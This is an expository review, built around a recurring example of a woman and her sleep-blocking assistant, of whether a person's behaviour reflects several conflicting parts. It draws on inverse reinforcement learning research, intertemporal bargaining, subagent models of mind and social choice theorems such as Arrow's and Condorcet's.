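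Computer scientists have built methods that learn several reward functions from one individual's behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses data from ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. The method estimates a set of reward functions and which one is guiding the animal at each step. With three reward functions, it found one for heading to the water, one for going home and one for exploring, and it predicted new data better than the methods it was compared with.

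But the data did not fix the number at three. The method's score on new data, where higher is better, rose from −0.87 with one reward function to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues settled on three because the maze had two obvious goals and the gains shrank after that. They also tested the method on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The score again kept rising up to six, the most they tried, but they showed four because the extra ones covered moments too brief to name. The four were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Those are mostly steps in one job, so several reward functions can fit someone with no inner conflict.

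In a simulation where Sheng and colleagues knew there were exactly two goals, their method again predicted behaviour best, but a method that assumed a single goal recovered one of the two goals slightly more accurately.

Another limit of their model is that an agent following one reward function plans as though it will keep following it. If Ana worked this way, she would have no reason to set a block at 9 a.m., because she would expect to still want sleep at 11:30.

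Other methods require the number of goals to be specified in advance. Mone and Oliehoek (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by grouping similar stretches of behaviour and then learning a reward function for each group. They designed the method for data from several experts with different aims. It might well separate Ana's mornings from her nights, but the time of day is enough to do that, and the separation would not show that two agents were responsible.

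### Assuming a planner

All these learning methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming something about how people pursue their goals. Sheng and colleagues, for example, assume that each step is a noisy attempt to maximise one reward function. Recent work examines how much an observer can recover under different assumptions.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership gives her a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she signs up. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. She looks as divided as Ana, even though she has one reward function and no parts.

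Skalse and Abate show that when people discount the future like this, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy. Somebody must first decide what "best" means, because the woman judges this differently when she buys the membership than when she is about to exercise.

A person may also still be finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues show that what an observer can conclude then depends on what kind of learner it assumes she is. If it assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out which option is best for her but has no guarantee of learning by how much. If it assumes instead that her choices come to follow the noisy formula from the start of this reference, it can also use how often she chooses each option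 to work out how strongly she prefers one to another. The 0.85 for Ana's preference for videos at night relied on that formula.

An observer can assume less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a limit, ε, on how far a person's behaviour can fall short of the best, then finds every reward function consistent with that limit. If ε is 0, Ana's late videos must be worth at least as much to her as the sleep she loses to them. If ε is 3, the sleep could be worth up to 3 more than the videos. The assumption is explicit, but choosing ε fixes in advance how large a mistake Ana could be making.

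Observing someone in different surroundings also helps once the observer has assumed a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if actions have different enough effects across the environments, a learned reward function will carry over to new environments even though the observer hasn't fully identified it. Observing Ana in more surroundings wouldn't help the observer choose a planner, because every pair in her table predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

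### Response times and brain data

An observer could also measure how people choose. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each choice between two options with three quantities:

log-odds of choosing the first option = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the first option would seem to the person after careful thought, β is how much attention she pays to the difference, and η is any pull towards one option regardless of merit. The observer sees only the total. For any Δ, some η makes the equation hold, so the observer can't use choices alone to distinguish what a person values from what she notices or does by default.

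Uneven attention can make a single, consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose Ana would, on reflection, rank sleep above a book and a book above videos. She picks sleep over the book 60% of the time and over the videos 60% of the time, but she picks the book over the videos 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. In each pair, she usually picks the option she ranks higher. Xing shows that the standard way of fitting one score to each option would still rank the book above sleep.

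Response times add information because people tend to take longer over close decisions. Xing analysed data from 25 people who made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. The task tested eyesight and was chosen because the right answers were known, so the results don't show how well the method works for preferences.

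There is some evidence that an observer can work out the parts from behaviour. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times made learning people's preferences between images much more efficient. *Time will tell* (2018) gives a condition on response times under which an observer can recover a preference without assuming anything about how noise is distributed. These approaches still depend on a link between speed and strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) sets out the usual theory, in which a stronger preference builds up evidence faster and so produces a quicker choice. But habits are quick too, so if Ana opens the video app in half a second at 11:30, she may want it very much or may hardly have thought about it.

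Looking inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, and she calls. She may want to win his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has those cards. She calls in both cases, but her internal reasoning differs, because she estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

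This works because the variables in Armstrong and Mindermann's example programs have helpful names, such as one for Bob's behaviour. Activity in a brain isn't labelled in this way. If a scan found activity in Ana's brain that rose and fell with the value of sleep, that would be evidence against some of the pairs in the table as accounts of how she works. But we would need a view about what makes something a preference before we could treat the activity as what she wants rather than as a prediction that she will be tired tomorrow.

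### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and when they are irrational, and often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgements, so people must share some assumptions they did not learn by observation. Armstrong later looked for a starting point in the comparisons people make within their own mental models.

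*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the point with David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case. It considers the reply that researchers can assume a framework, such as a utility function, and use data to fill in the details, but answers that choosing the framework is already a value judgement. That is right, but the data is still useful. If the assistant assumes that Ana wants to be rested, for instance, it can learn from her record how much sleep she will give up for a friend's birthday, or which nights are hardest for her.

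Different reasonable assumptions lead to different answers. If plans made in advance show what a person wants, and late-night departures from them are mistakes, the assistant should keep the block. It should lift the block if people instead learn what they want only when the option is in front of them. An AI trained on human writing would presumably pick up both ideas, since people argue for both.

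An observer would have to assume even the number of parts. Ana's wish to watch videos could be described as one part, or as two: a wish for fun and a wish to put off tomorrow. Both descriptions could fit everything she does, but if the parts were to vote, watching videos would get one more vote under the second.

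## When do conflicting parts act like a single agent?

Ana's assistant may not need to know how many parts she has. Companies and governments are full of people who disagree, yet outsiders can still make deals with them. The assistant could deal with Ana in the same way if her parts' choices are consistent with one another.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala suggests, as a rough test, that people are coherent if they switch to a better way of pursuing their goals once they become aware of it. For example, someone who learns that doing chores in another order would save time will probably change the order. But a person can know for years that they would feel better if they went to bed on time and still stay up late, which fails the test.

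### Bargaining with later selves

Someone can fail this test just by giving extra weight to the present, as people do when they take $10 today over $11 tomorrow. Economists call this present bias. If Ana halves the value of anything she has to wait for, she takes 6 units of enjoyment today over 10 tomorrow, because the 10 is worth only 5 to her. But yesterday, when both rewards were still in the future, they were worth 3 and 5, so she planned to wait. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* uses the same kind of discounting to model smoking, where the pleasure comes now and the damage to health comes later.

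Present bias can cost money. If the blocking app charged Ana $1 each morning to set the block and $1 each night to lift it, she could spend $14 a week and still stay up late every night. All her parts would presumably rather keep the $14.

One defence is to remove the temptation in advance. Ainslie and Monterosso report in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that even some pigeons do this. These pigeons reliably chose a small amount of food now over a larger amount later, but beforehand they would peck a key that took the small amount away. Willpower has to work differently, because it leaves the temptation available.

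George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, thinks willpower comes from deciding about many occasions at once. Suppose Ana faces the same choice tonight and tomorrow night. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her now, while waiting both times is worth 5 + 5 = 10. So she prefers to wait on both nights, although she wouldn't wait if she were deciding about tonight alone. Ainslie's own formula is the one from the gym example, with an added constant for impatience. If that constant is 1 per day, Ana has to combine four nights before she prefers waiting, which is then worth 12.8 to her, compared with 12.5 for taking the smaller rewards. If she discounted by the same proportion every day, combining nights would never change her preference.

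Experiments support this prediction. Students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when one choice covered five weeks than when they chose again each week. Eight rats also tolerated longer delays for sugar water when one choice covered three trials.

Ana can decide about each night separately, but she may treat tonight as evidence about the rest. If she gives in now, she will expect to give in tomorrow, so by watching one video she loses the prospect of many good mornings. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Tonight's Ana would most like to watch videos and have every later Ana go to bed on time, but if she watches, she can't count on the later Anas to do that.

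They illustrate this with a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells him that he will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever he does, he has no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel tells him instead that he will never smoke again after today, he still has little reason to refuse it. Refusing is worth the effort only if his future smoking is undecided and today's choice affects what he expects of himself. Consistent with this, students became more willing to wait when researchers merely suggested that their current choices might predict their later ones, though the effect was smaller than when one choice settled all five weeks.

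Ainslie (2013) explains in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* that the arrangement is fragile. Ana can make an exception for her birthday without much damage, but if she makes one for every good series, she will stop believing her own resolution. A single lapse can have the same effect. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcohol or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol increased their craving, but the alcohol itself did not. He acknowledges that such self-prediction is very hard to test directly.

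If Ainslie is right, lifting the block affects more than one night's sleep. But keeping it could also do harm. If Ana knows the assistant will send her to bed every night from now on, she is like the smoker whose angel promises that he will never smoke again. Her choice tonight no longer sets a precedent, so she has less reason to resist on her own.

Unlike ordinary players, Ana's selves act one after another, and a later self can't punish an earlier one. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, compares them to two farmers described by David Hume. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but their corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he doesn't help, and both lose their crops. Ainslie replies that the prospect of later selves giving up works like a threat, even though none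 of them intends it as a punishment. Gold thinks people can also escape the dilemma by asking a different question. Instead of asking what she should do now, Ana could ask what she should do as a person who exists over time. She would then work out the best plan for the whole series of selves and do tonight's part of it.

Newall and Peacey (2026) explain these reversals without successive selves. In *It will be worth it, in the end*, they propose that people discount the future consistently but imagine it only up to a certain point and ignore the rest. They cite a study in which people continued a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin addicts' stories looked ahead nine days on average, compared with 4.7 years for people without an addiction. On this account, the assistant should help Ana picture tomorrow's meeting, and she may not need a binding rule. Newall and Peacey leave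 most of the testing of their theoretical model to others, but they point out that many laboratory results don't fit Ainslie's kind of discounting.

### Dilemmas between parts that coexist

Parts could also interfere with one another at a single moment. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenged the common assumption that a person's choices reveal her preferences in a way that a group's may not. He thought a prisoner's dilemma could arise inside one person.

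Suppose Ana has one part that wants sleep and another that wants entertainment. Each can compromise or hold out. In this table, 4 is a part's best outcome and 1 its worst, with the sleep part's number first:

| | Entertainment part compromises | Entertainment part holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Sleep part compromises** | One episode, then bed (3, 3) | Videos until two (1, 4) |
| **Sleep part holds out** | Straight to bed (4, 1) | Scrolling in bed, feeling guilty (2, 2) |

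Each part gets more by holding out, whatever the other does. Ana therefore spends the evening scrolling in bed, though both parts would prefer one episode followed by sleep. These payoffs fit the structure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: a temptation of 4 for defecting alone, a reward of 3 for cooperating, a punishment of 2 when both defect, and a "sucker" payoff of 1. An assistant that learned from Ana's behaviour would conclude that she likes scrolling in bed.

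Moreh questioned Kavka's proposal in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?* (1993), and Kavka defended it in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993). One reason to doubt the proposal is that the prisoners in the original story sit in separate cells and can't coordinate, whereas Ana's parts share a brain. If anything in that brain can compare the four outcomes and choose one, it can pick the single episode. The dilemma arises only if nothing has that much control. It could arise under the bidding account of action selection, because a system that weakens its own bid has no guarantee that its rival will do the same. But the parts would also have to respond to what they expect from each other, and the evidence that the brain contains such agents is weak.

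Peterson (2015), in *The inner struggle*, traces the idea of competing subagents to a possible reading of Plato, who described a thirsty man with one thing in his soul telling him to drink and another forbidding it. On this reading, the man's action is the outcome of a game between the two.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Parts can disagree without being so wasteful. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) imagines a two-member committee that has a pizza and is sometimes offered a different one. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. They swap only if neither objects. They will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but they won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

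The committee's preferences are incomplete, so no ordinary utility function describes them. It ranks neither of these pizzas above the other, but it isn't indifferent between them either. If it were indifferent, it would swap pepperoni for mushroom if someone added a small bonus that only the mushroom lover cared about, but here the pepperoni lover would still refuse.

A trader also can't exploit the committee the way the blocking app exploited Ana, because the committee only accepts swaps that leave each member at least as well off as before. If both members care about money, no series of swaps can leave them with their original pizza and less money.

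The committee's choices can also depend on its history. Two committees with the same tastes can end up with different pizzas because one received pepperoni first and the other mushroom. Wentworth gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we count "in New York from Washington" and "in New York from Philadelphia" as different states. Wentworth proposes that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

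Wentworth took this as theoretical support for the view that people contain negotiating subagents. But it shows only that a committee could produce such behaviour, and an observer can invent committees with few constraints. The model also doesn't fit Ana well, because a committee with vetoes would leave the block as it was, while she sets it every morning and lifts it every night. It fits her better once she is in bed, where one part vetoes stopping the next episode if it starts automatically, and another vetoes starting it if it doesn't. The assistant could then decide whether she keeps watching by turning autoplay on or off, and she would seem to prefer whatever it chose.

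### Why the committee might merge

Four years later, Wentworth decided that he had been wrong about waste. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee of this kind can do better by its members' own standards if they give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings like this:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
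|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 2 on average to David and 1.5 to John. If both waive these vetoes, they still have anchovy half the time, but they have pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. This raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

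This works because the two offers are equally common. If the pepperoni offer came up three times as often as the anchovy offer, David would lose by always waiving his veto. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which David waives his veto with a probability of one in three. The amount of anchovy then stays the same, and both men gain again. They argue that members have a reason to keep making such agreements until the committee ranks all the options as a single agent would.

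Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with their own argument. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no lottery may look good to both. The value of a pizza may also change as the chances to trade it run out. The members are also oddly short-sighted, because they consider the future when they sign the agreement but ignore it when they trade.

That last problem is serious because the deal depends on foresight. If John and David can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, they can accept both trades as a package without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom, since both prefer the final result. If they can't see the second offer coming, they have no reason to sign. The argument works better if something else shapes a short-sighted committee in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a designer could do so.

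Ana's parts also have nothing to enforce their agreements. John can hold David to a signed contract, but the part of Ana that wants videos can agree to anything at nine in the morning and ignore it at 11:30. An assistant could enforce the agreements, but it would then also influence which one the parts reached, because usually more than one would benefit them all. Choosing among these raises the question of how to combine the parts' preferences fairly.

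### Protectors that overrule the planner

In Sotala's account, some parts have far more power than others. He describes a default planner that looks for the best thing to do, and protectors that override it when they detect a danger the person has met before. The planner may realise that a protector is causing trouble but can't overrule it. It also can't directly access the protector's goals, so it may take a long time to find a plan that avoids both the old danger and the new trouble. Sotala says the mind often adds another protector instead.

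His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult, he takes on so much that he neglects his own needs, and a second protector starts keeping him away from people who might ask for things. He can't avoid everyone, so he still promises too much. A third protector then makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Eventually people learn not to ask him for anything important.

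Eric's life is not going well, but each layer solves a problem that the previous one left. If an assistant treated his exhaustion as a simple fault and gave him more energy, he might go back to doing whatever anyone asked. If it took his agreement at face value, it would fill his calendar.

Sotala concludes that weakness of will, or akrasia, is "subagent disagreement about what to do". He thinks people can change when the mind as a whole is confident enough that the new behaviour is better, no powerful protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. This explains why good advice often fails, since the part that accepts the advice may not be the part that needs convincing.

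This appealing account risks being true by definition, because if Ana keeps watching videos, Sotala can always say that some part of her remained unconvinced. To test it, someone would have to identify the objection independently and predict that answering it would change what she does. For example, Ana might stay up late because that is the only hour when nobody asks anything of her. If so, a free hour at seven in the evening should weaken the habit more than another article about sleep would. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* reports no such test of Eric's layers, which are an illustration.

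The post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* treats weakness of will more like pollution. When Maud's alarm rings at six, the Maud who gets up bears all the discomfort, and the later Mauds get the benefits. The suggested remedies include rewarding the early Maud with a hot shower and asking a friend to hold her to the plan. The friend could help even if Maud's brain contains no small agents to negotiate with, because the friend deals with Maud as a whole.

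### Agents made of agents

All these accounts describe particular arrangements, and nobody has a general theory of how agents combine into larger agents. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls such a theory a missing piece in AI alignment. He counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. That is often true of a company but rarely of a crowd in a shopping centre.

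Kulveit wants a theory that describes the whole and its members with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also cover conflict between levels, such as a whole gaining power at its members' expense. He observes that some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to get his own desires to trust the whole. He would like mathematics that could express this difference, including what it would mean for a person to be kind to her parts. He has not yet supplied such a theory.

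Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, have proved results about one version of the problem. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Its welfare when an outcome occurs is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. To combine agents, they multiply their probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the agent's weight, and rescale the results to add up to one:

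P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

The composite is also a set of probabilities, so it is the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit wanted. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

When there are only two possible outcomes, it is impossible for one member to gain without another losing. Suppose one part of Ana gives sleep a probability of 0.9 and videos 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The composite's probability of sleep must fall somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, so the part that cares more about sleep loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Here is an example with equal weights:

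| Outcome | Sleep part | Entertainment part | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to bed | 30% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| One episode, then bed | 69.9% | 69.9% | 95.3% |
| Videos until two | 0.1% | 30% | 2.4% |

Each part's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53, because the composite nearly always picks the outcome that both find acceptable. If a lottery instead gave one part full control each night, each part's expected welfare would fall to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that such lotteries can never help one part without hurting another.

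This suggests that an assistant may help by offering Ana one episode as well as a choice between keeping the block and lifting it, though in the example both parts already like the single episode best. If each gave 55% to its own extreme and 44.9% to the single episode, both would do worse in the composite, falling from −0.70 to −1.08. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents can't all benefit from forming a composite, whatever their weights. A composite that benefits an agent may still harm one of that agent's own parts. For example, Ana might gain from joining a lively household while the part of her that wants sleep is worse off.

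This definition of welfare makes most sense for language models, whose training rewards them for giving high probability to the text that comes next. It is less clear that a person's parts are better off when their predictions come true. The comparison with acting alone is also awkward here, because Ana's parts share one body and neither can leave. The parts might reasonably accept a composite that gave each less than it would get alone, if the alternative was scrolling in bed.

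## Can the preferences of the parts be combined fairly?

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members into a single decision. It offers several ways to choose between the agreements that Ana's parts might reach. Economists and philosophers developed it with voters in mind, but its proofs apply to anything that ranks options, including the parts of a person.

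Suppose that at 11:30 Ana can sleep, watch a video or work on her notes for tomorrow's meeting. Three of her parts rank these options differently:

| Part | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Sleep | Video | Work |
| Fun | Video | Work | Sleep |
| Ambition | Work | Sleep | Video |

The fun part puts sleep last because even work is more interesting than lying in the dark. If the parts vote on two options at a time, sleep beats video by two votes to one, video beats work, and work beats sleep. Each part has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that no option is then best, because a majority always prefers something else.

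Whoever chooses the order of the questions can now decide the result. If the assistant asks Ana to choose between video and work, then between the winner and sleep, she goes to bed. If it starts with sleep and video, she ends up working. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, count this among the costs of cyclic preferences. They also point out that requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent cycles, since twelve options can form one even when eleven out of twelve criteria must agree.

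Vienneau (2015) wonders whether an outsider could change the context so that a person's selves use a different voting procedure. A video service might try this by asking Ana which option she likes best but never which one she most wants to avoid.

### Arrow's conditions inside one head

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet a few modest conditions:

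- Unrestricted domain: the rule works however the voters rank the options.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preference between two options always prevails.

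Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule for combining preferences meets all five of his conditions. The proof works with only two voters, so it also applies to Goethe's Faust, who complained of having two souls. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause used Faust as their example in 1986 when they applied Arrow's theorem to divided individuals. But the conditions may be less reasonable for the parts of one person than for separate voters.

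Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because we may have to choose a rule before we know what the voters want. A company that designs one assistant for millions of users is in that position. Ana's assistant could learn what she wants before choosing a rule, and some rankings will never come up, since a part that wants rest won't prefer an all-nighter to bed. Voting also works well when the options lie on a single scale and each part prefers options closer to its favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of such voters never produces a cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. If the rest part wants lights out at 10:30, ambition at midnight and fun at 1:30, midnight wins. The assistant could avoid the cycle by asking the parts about bedtimes, though it would still have to settle what Ana does until midnight.

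Combining preferences fairly is harder when several divided people share a decision. Suppose Ana and her flatmates each rank the options one way for rest and another way for fun. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List assumes that everyone's rankings for rest fit one scale and everyone's rankings for fun fit another. He proves that any rule meeting the Pareto and independence conditions must still make either rest or fun dominant and use the other at most to break ties. List thinks a fixed order of priority is defensible when people agree on what matters most, but they often disagree about that.

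It seems more reasonable to expect a consistent ranking from one person than from a group. James Buchanan objected that Arrow had expected a group to be as consistent as an individual, but that objection doesn't cover Ana, who is an individual. Nurmi, however, argues in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that a reasonable individual can have cyclic preferences too. He imagines someone comparing three universities on publications, teaching and external impact. She gives the three criteria equal weight and prefers whichever university does better on two of them, which can lead to a cycle. Nurmi sees nothing irrational in this, because her reasons for preferring the first university to the second may differ from her reasons for preferring the second to the third. Ana's preferences may be reasonable in the same way, but the assistant still has to act at 11:30.

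A weaker version of the demand requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be consistent. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that meet this version and Arrow's other conditions are those under which some group of voters decides by unanimity and each member has a veto. Such a group is very close to Wentworth's pizza committee.

The Pareto condition is hard to reject for someone's parts. If all of Ana's parts prefer another episode to bed, no part of her objects to it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that an option everyone prefers may still not be best, because other things, such as rights, also matter. A doctor might likewise think that Ana should go to bed. That is a reason to doubt whether an assistant should serve her preferences, however it combines them.

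Arrow's independence condition is more doubtful. It shares its name with the rule the diner broke, but that rule compares one person's choices from different menus, while Arrow's compares the results of a vote when the voters' rankings change.

The Borda count, a well-known voting method, violates Arrow's condition. It gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. If two of Ana's parts prefer sleep to a video and one prefers the video, sleep wins by two points to one. Suppose the app then replaces the video with three nearly identical episodes, which all the parts rank in the same order. Sleep now gets three points from each of its two supporters, or six in total. The top episode gets two points from each of them and three from the other part, so it wins with seven.

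This affects AI systems that learn from people's comparisons. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard way of learning a reward function ranks answers as a Borda count would, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Near-duplicate answers can therefore distort the learned reward function. Halpern and colleagues discuss disagreement between people, but an assistant trained on comparisons Ana made in different moods would have the same weakness, and might favour videos partly because there are so many of them.

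The independence condition protects against this, but it also discards useful information. If a part ranks work between sleep and video, its preference for sleep over video may be stronger than if the two were next to each other. Arrow's defence was that nobody can observe preferences among options that aren't available. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames the influence of logical positivism, whose followers distrusted anything unobservable. An assistant that can ask Ana about work has even less reason to ignore her answer.

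A dictator is also less objectionable inside a person than in a country. If Ana's parts are only processes, overruling one of them wrongs nobody. A dictator in Arrow's sense also need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a member of a three-person committee who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. This is possible only because his preferences don't vary independently of the others', which breaks the condition of unrestricted domain. Similarly, a part of Ana that summed up what her other parts wanted would be a dictator in this sense, but a harmless one.

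A part with only one concern would make a bad dictator. An Arrow dictator's preference prevails even when it has little at stake, so a dictator that cared only about rest would take Ana home from her sister's wedding to gain ten minutes' sleep.

### Do people choose in circles?

Perhaps people's criteria really do vote. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by several criteria will sometimes have cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

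| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In each pair, the candidate they preferred was better on two of the three criteria. No student had the opposite cycle, though we would expect about half of the cycles to go that way if carelessness caused them. Of the 45 students without a cycle, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

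May took this as evidence that the 17 students were using majority rule. But each student made each choice only once, so their preferences may have changed between questions. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who teaches in three different buildings and always meets her student at the place nearest to where she is teaching that day. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. On any given day, however, her preferences form a consistent ranking.

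Suppose, in the same way, that each of May's students thought about only one criterion per question, picked at random. The chance of choosing A over B would be 2/3, as would the chances of choosing B over C and C over A. The chance of the whole cycle would be (2/3)³, or 8/27, so about 18 of the 62 students would show it and about two would show the opposite one. This model is too simple, since it predicts that only nine students would follow the order of intelligence. But even without any voting, it produces roughly as many cycles as May found. His experiment therefore can't show whether the students took a majority vote of their criteria or used one criterion at a time.

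To separate the two, researchers need to ask each person the same questions many times. If someone always has a consistent ranking, but not always the same one, her choices must satisfy this inequality for any three options:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor only just satisfies it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of people and animals. In the many data sets they could test, violations were about as common as chance would produce. In *Transitive mate preferences* (2021), Wang, He and He returned to May's subject and had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Few participants showed cycles, and models with consistent rankings best described most participants.

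Researchers may find cycles more easily when they look for them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries over which individual preferences might cycle, and they argue that rankings that change but are each consistent can't fully explain the choices people made. An assistant should be prepared for cycles but has little reason to expect them every evening. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also note that people who realise they are in a cycle can often get out of it by weighing one criterion against another. If the assistant pointed out the cycle to Ana, she might break it herself.

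### Parts with nothing to say

So far, every part has had an opinion about every choice, but Ana's rest part may not care whether she watches a comedy or a documentary, or may be unable to compare them. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) studies people whose identities have such gaps in their rankings. It finds that, under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity dictates the person's preferences, and the gaps in its ranking become gaps in theirs. If the rest part were the dictator, Ana could not prefer the comedy to the documentary, even if all her other parts did.

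Binder then required the parts to share power a little more equally. Under this requirement, no rule could guarantee even an acyclic preference, which is a weaker demand than a full ranking because it only forbids loops. Binder also showed that the problem can be avoided by assuming that the parts are minimally consistent with one another. This requires much less than agreement, so a divided person might well meet it. But an assistant would have to check that she does, and the people who most need help would be the most likely to fail.

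### Values are not voters

The philosopher Susan Hurley had a more basic objection to treating a person's values like voters. Arrow's proof depends on what a rule would do if the voters ranked the same options differently. A voter can change her ranking of two candidates who haven't changed, but a value's ranking can't change unless the options do. If kindness favours visiting a sick friend over ignoring him, it always will unless something about the friend or the visit changes. Many combinations of rankings that Arrow's rule must handle are therefore impossible.

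Whether Hurley's objection works depends on what Ana's parts are. If "rest" means how rested she will be tomorrow, the facts about sleep determine how it ranks eight hours against five. If "fun" is a craving for videos, it could disappear next week even if the videos were just as good. So the objection works for considerations that bear on a choice but not for drives, and most models of mind in this debate are about drives.

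Other theorists proved impossibility results that use only one set of rankings, which seems to avoid the objection, but these results require a rule to treat two choices alike whenever the parts split over them in the same way. If Ana's parts split over whether to sleep or watch a video exactly as they split over whether to take her medicine or skip it, the rule would have to side with the same parts both times, even if skipping the medicine could put her in hospital.

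Edmundson (2009), in *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence*, accepts that Hurley found May's assumptions implausibly strong, but thinks her objection leaves open the possibility that values themselves are intransitive. He sees no good reason to be confident that they are transitive.

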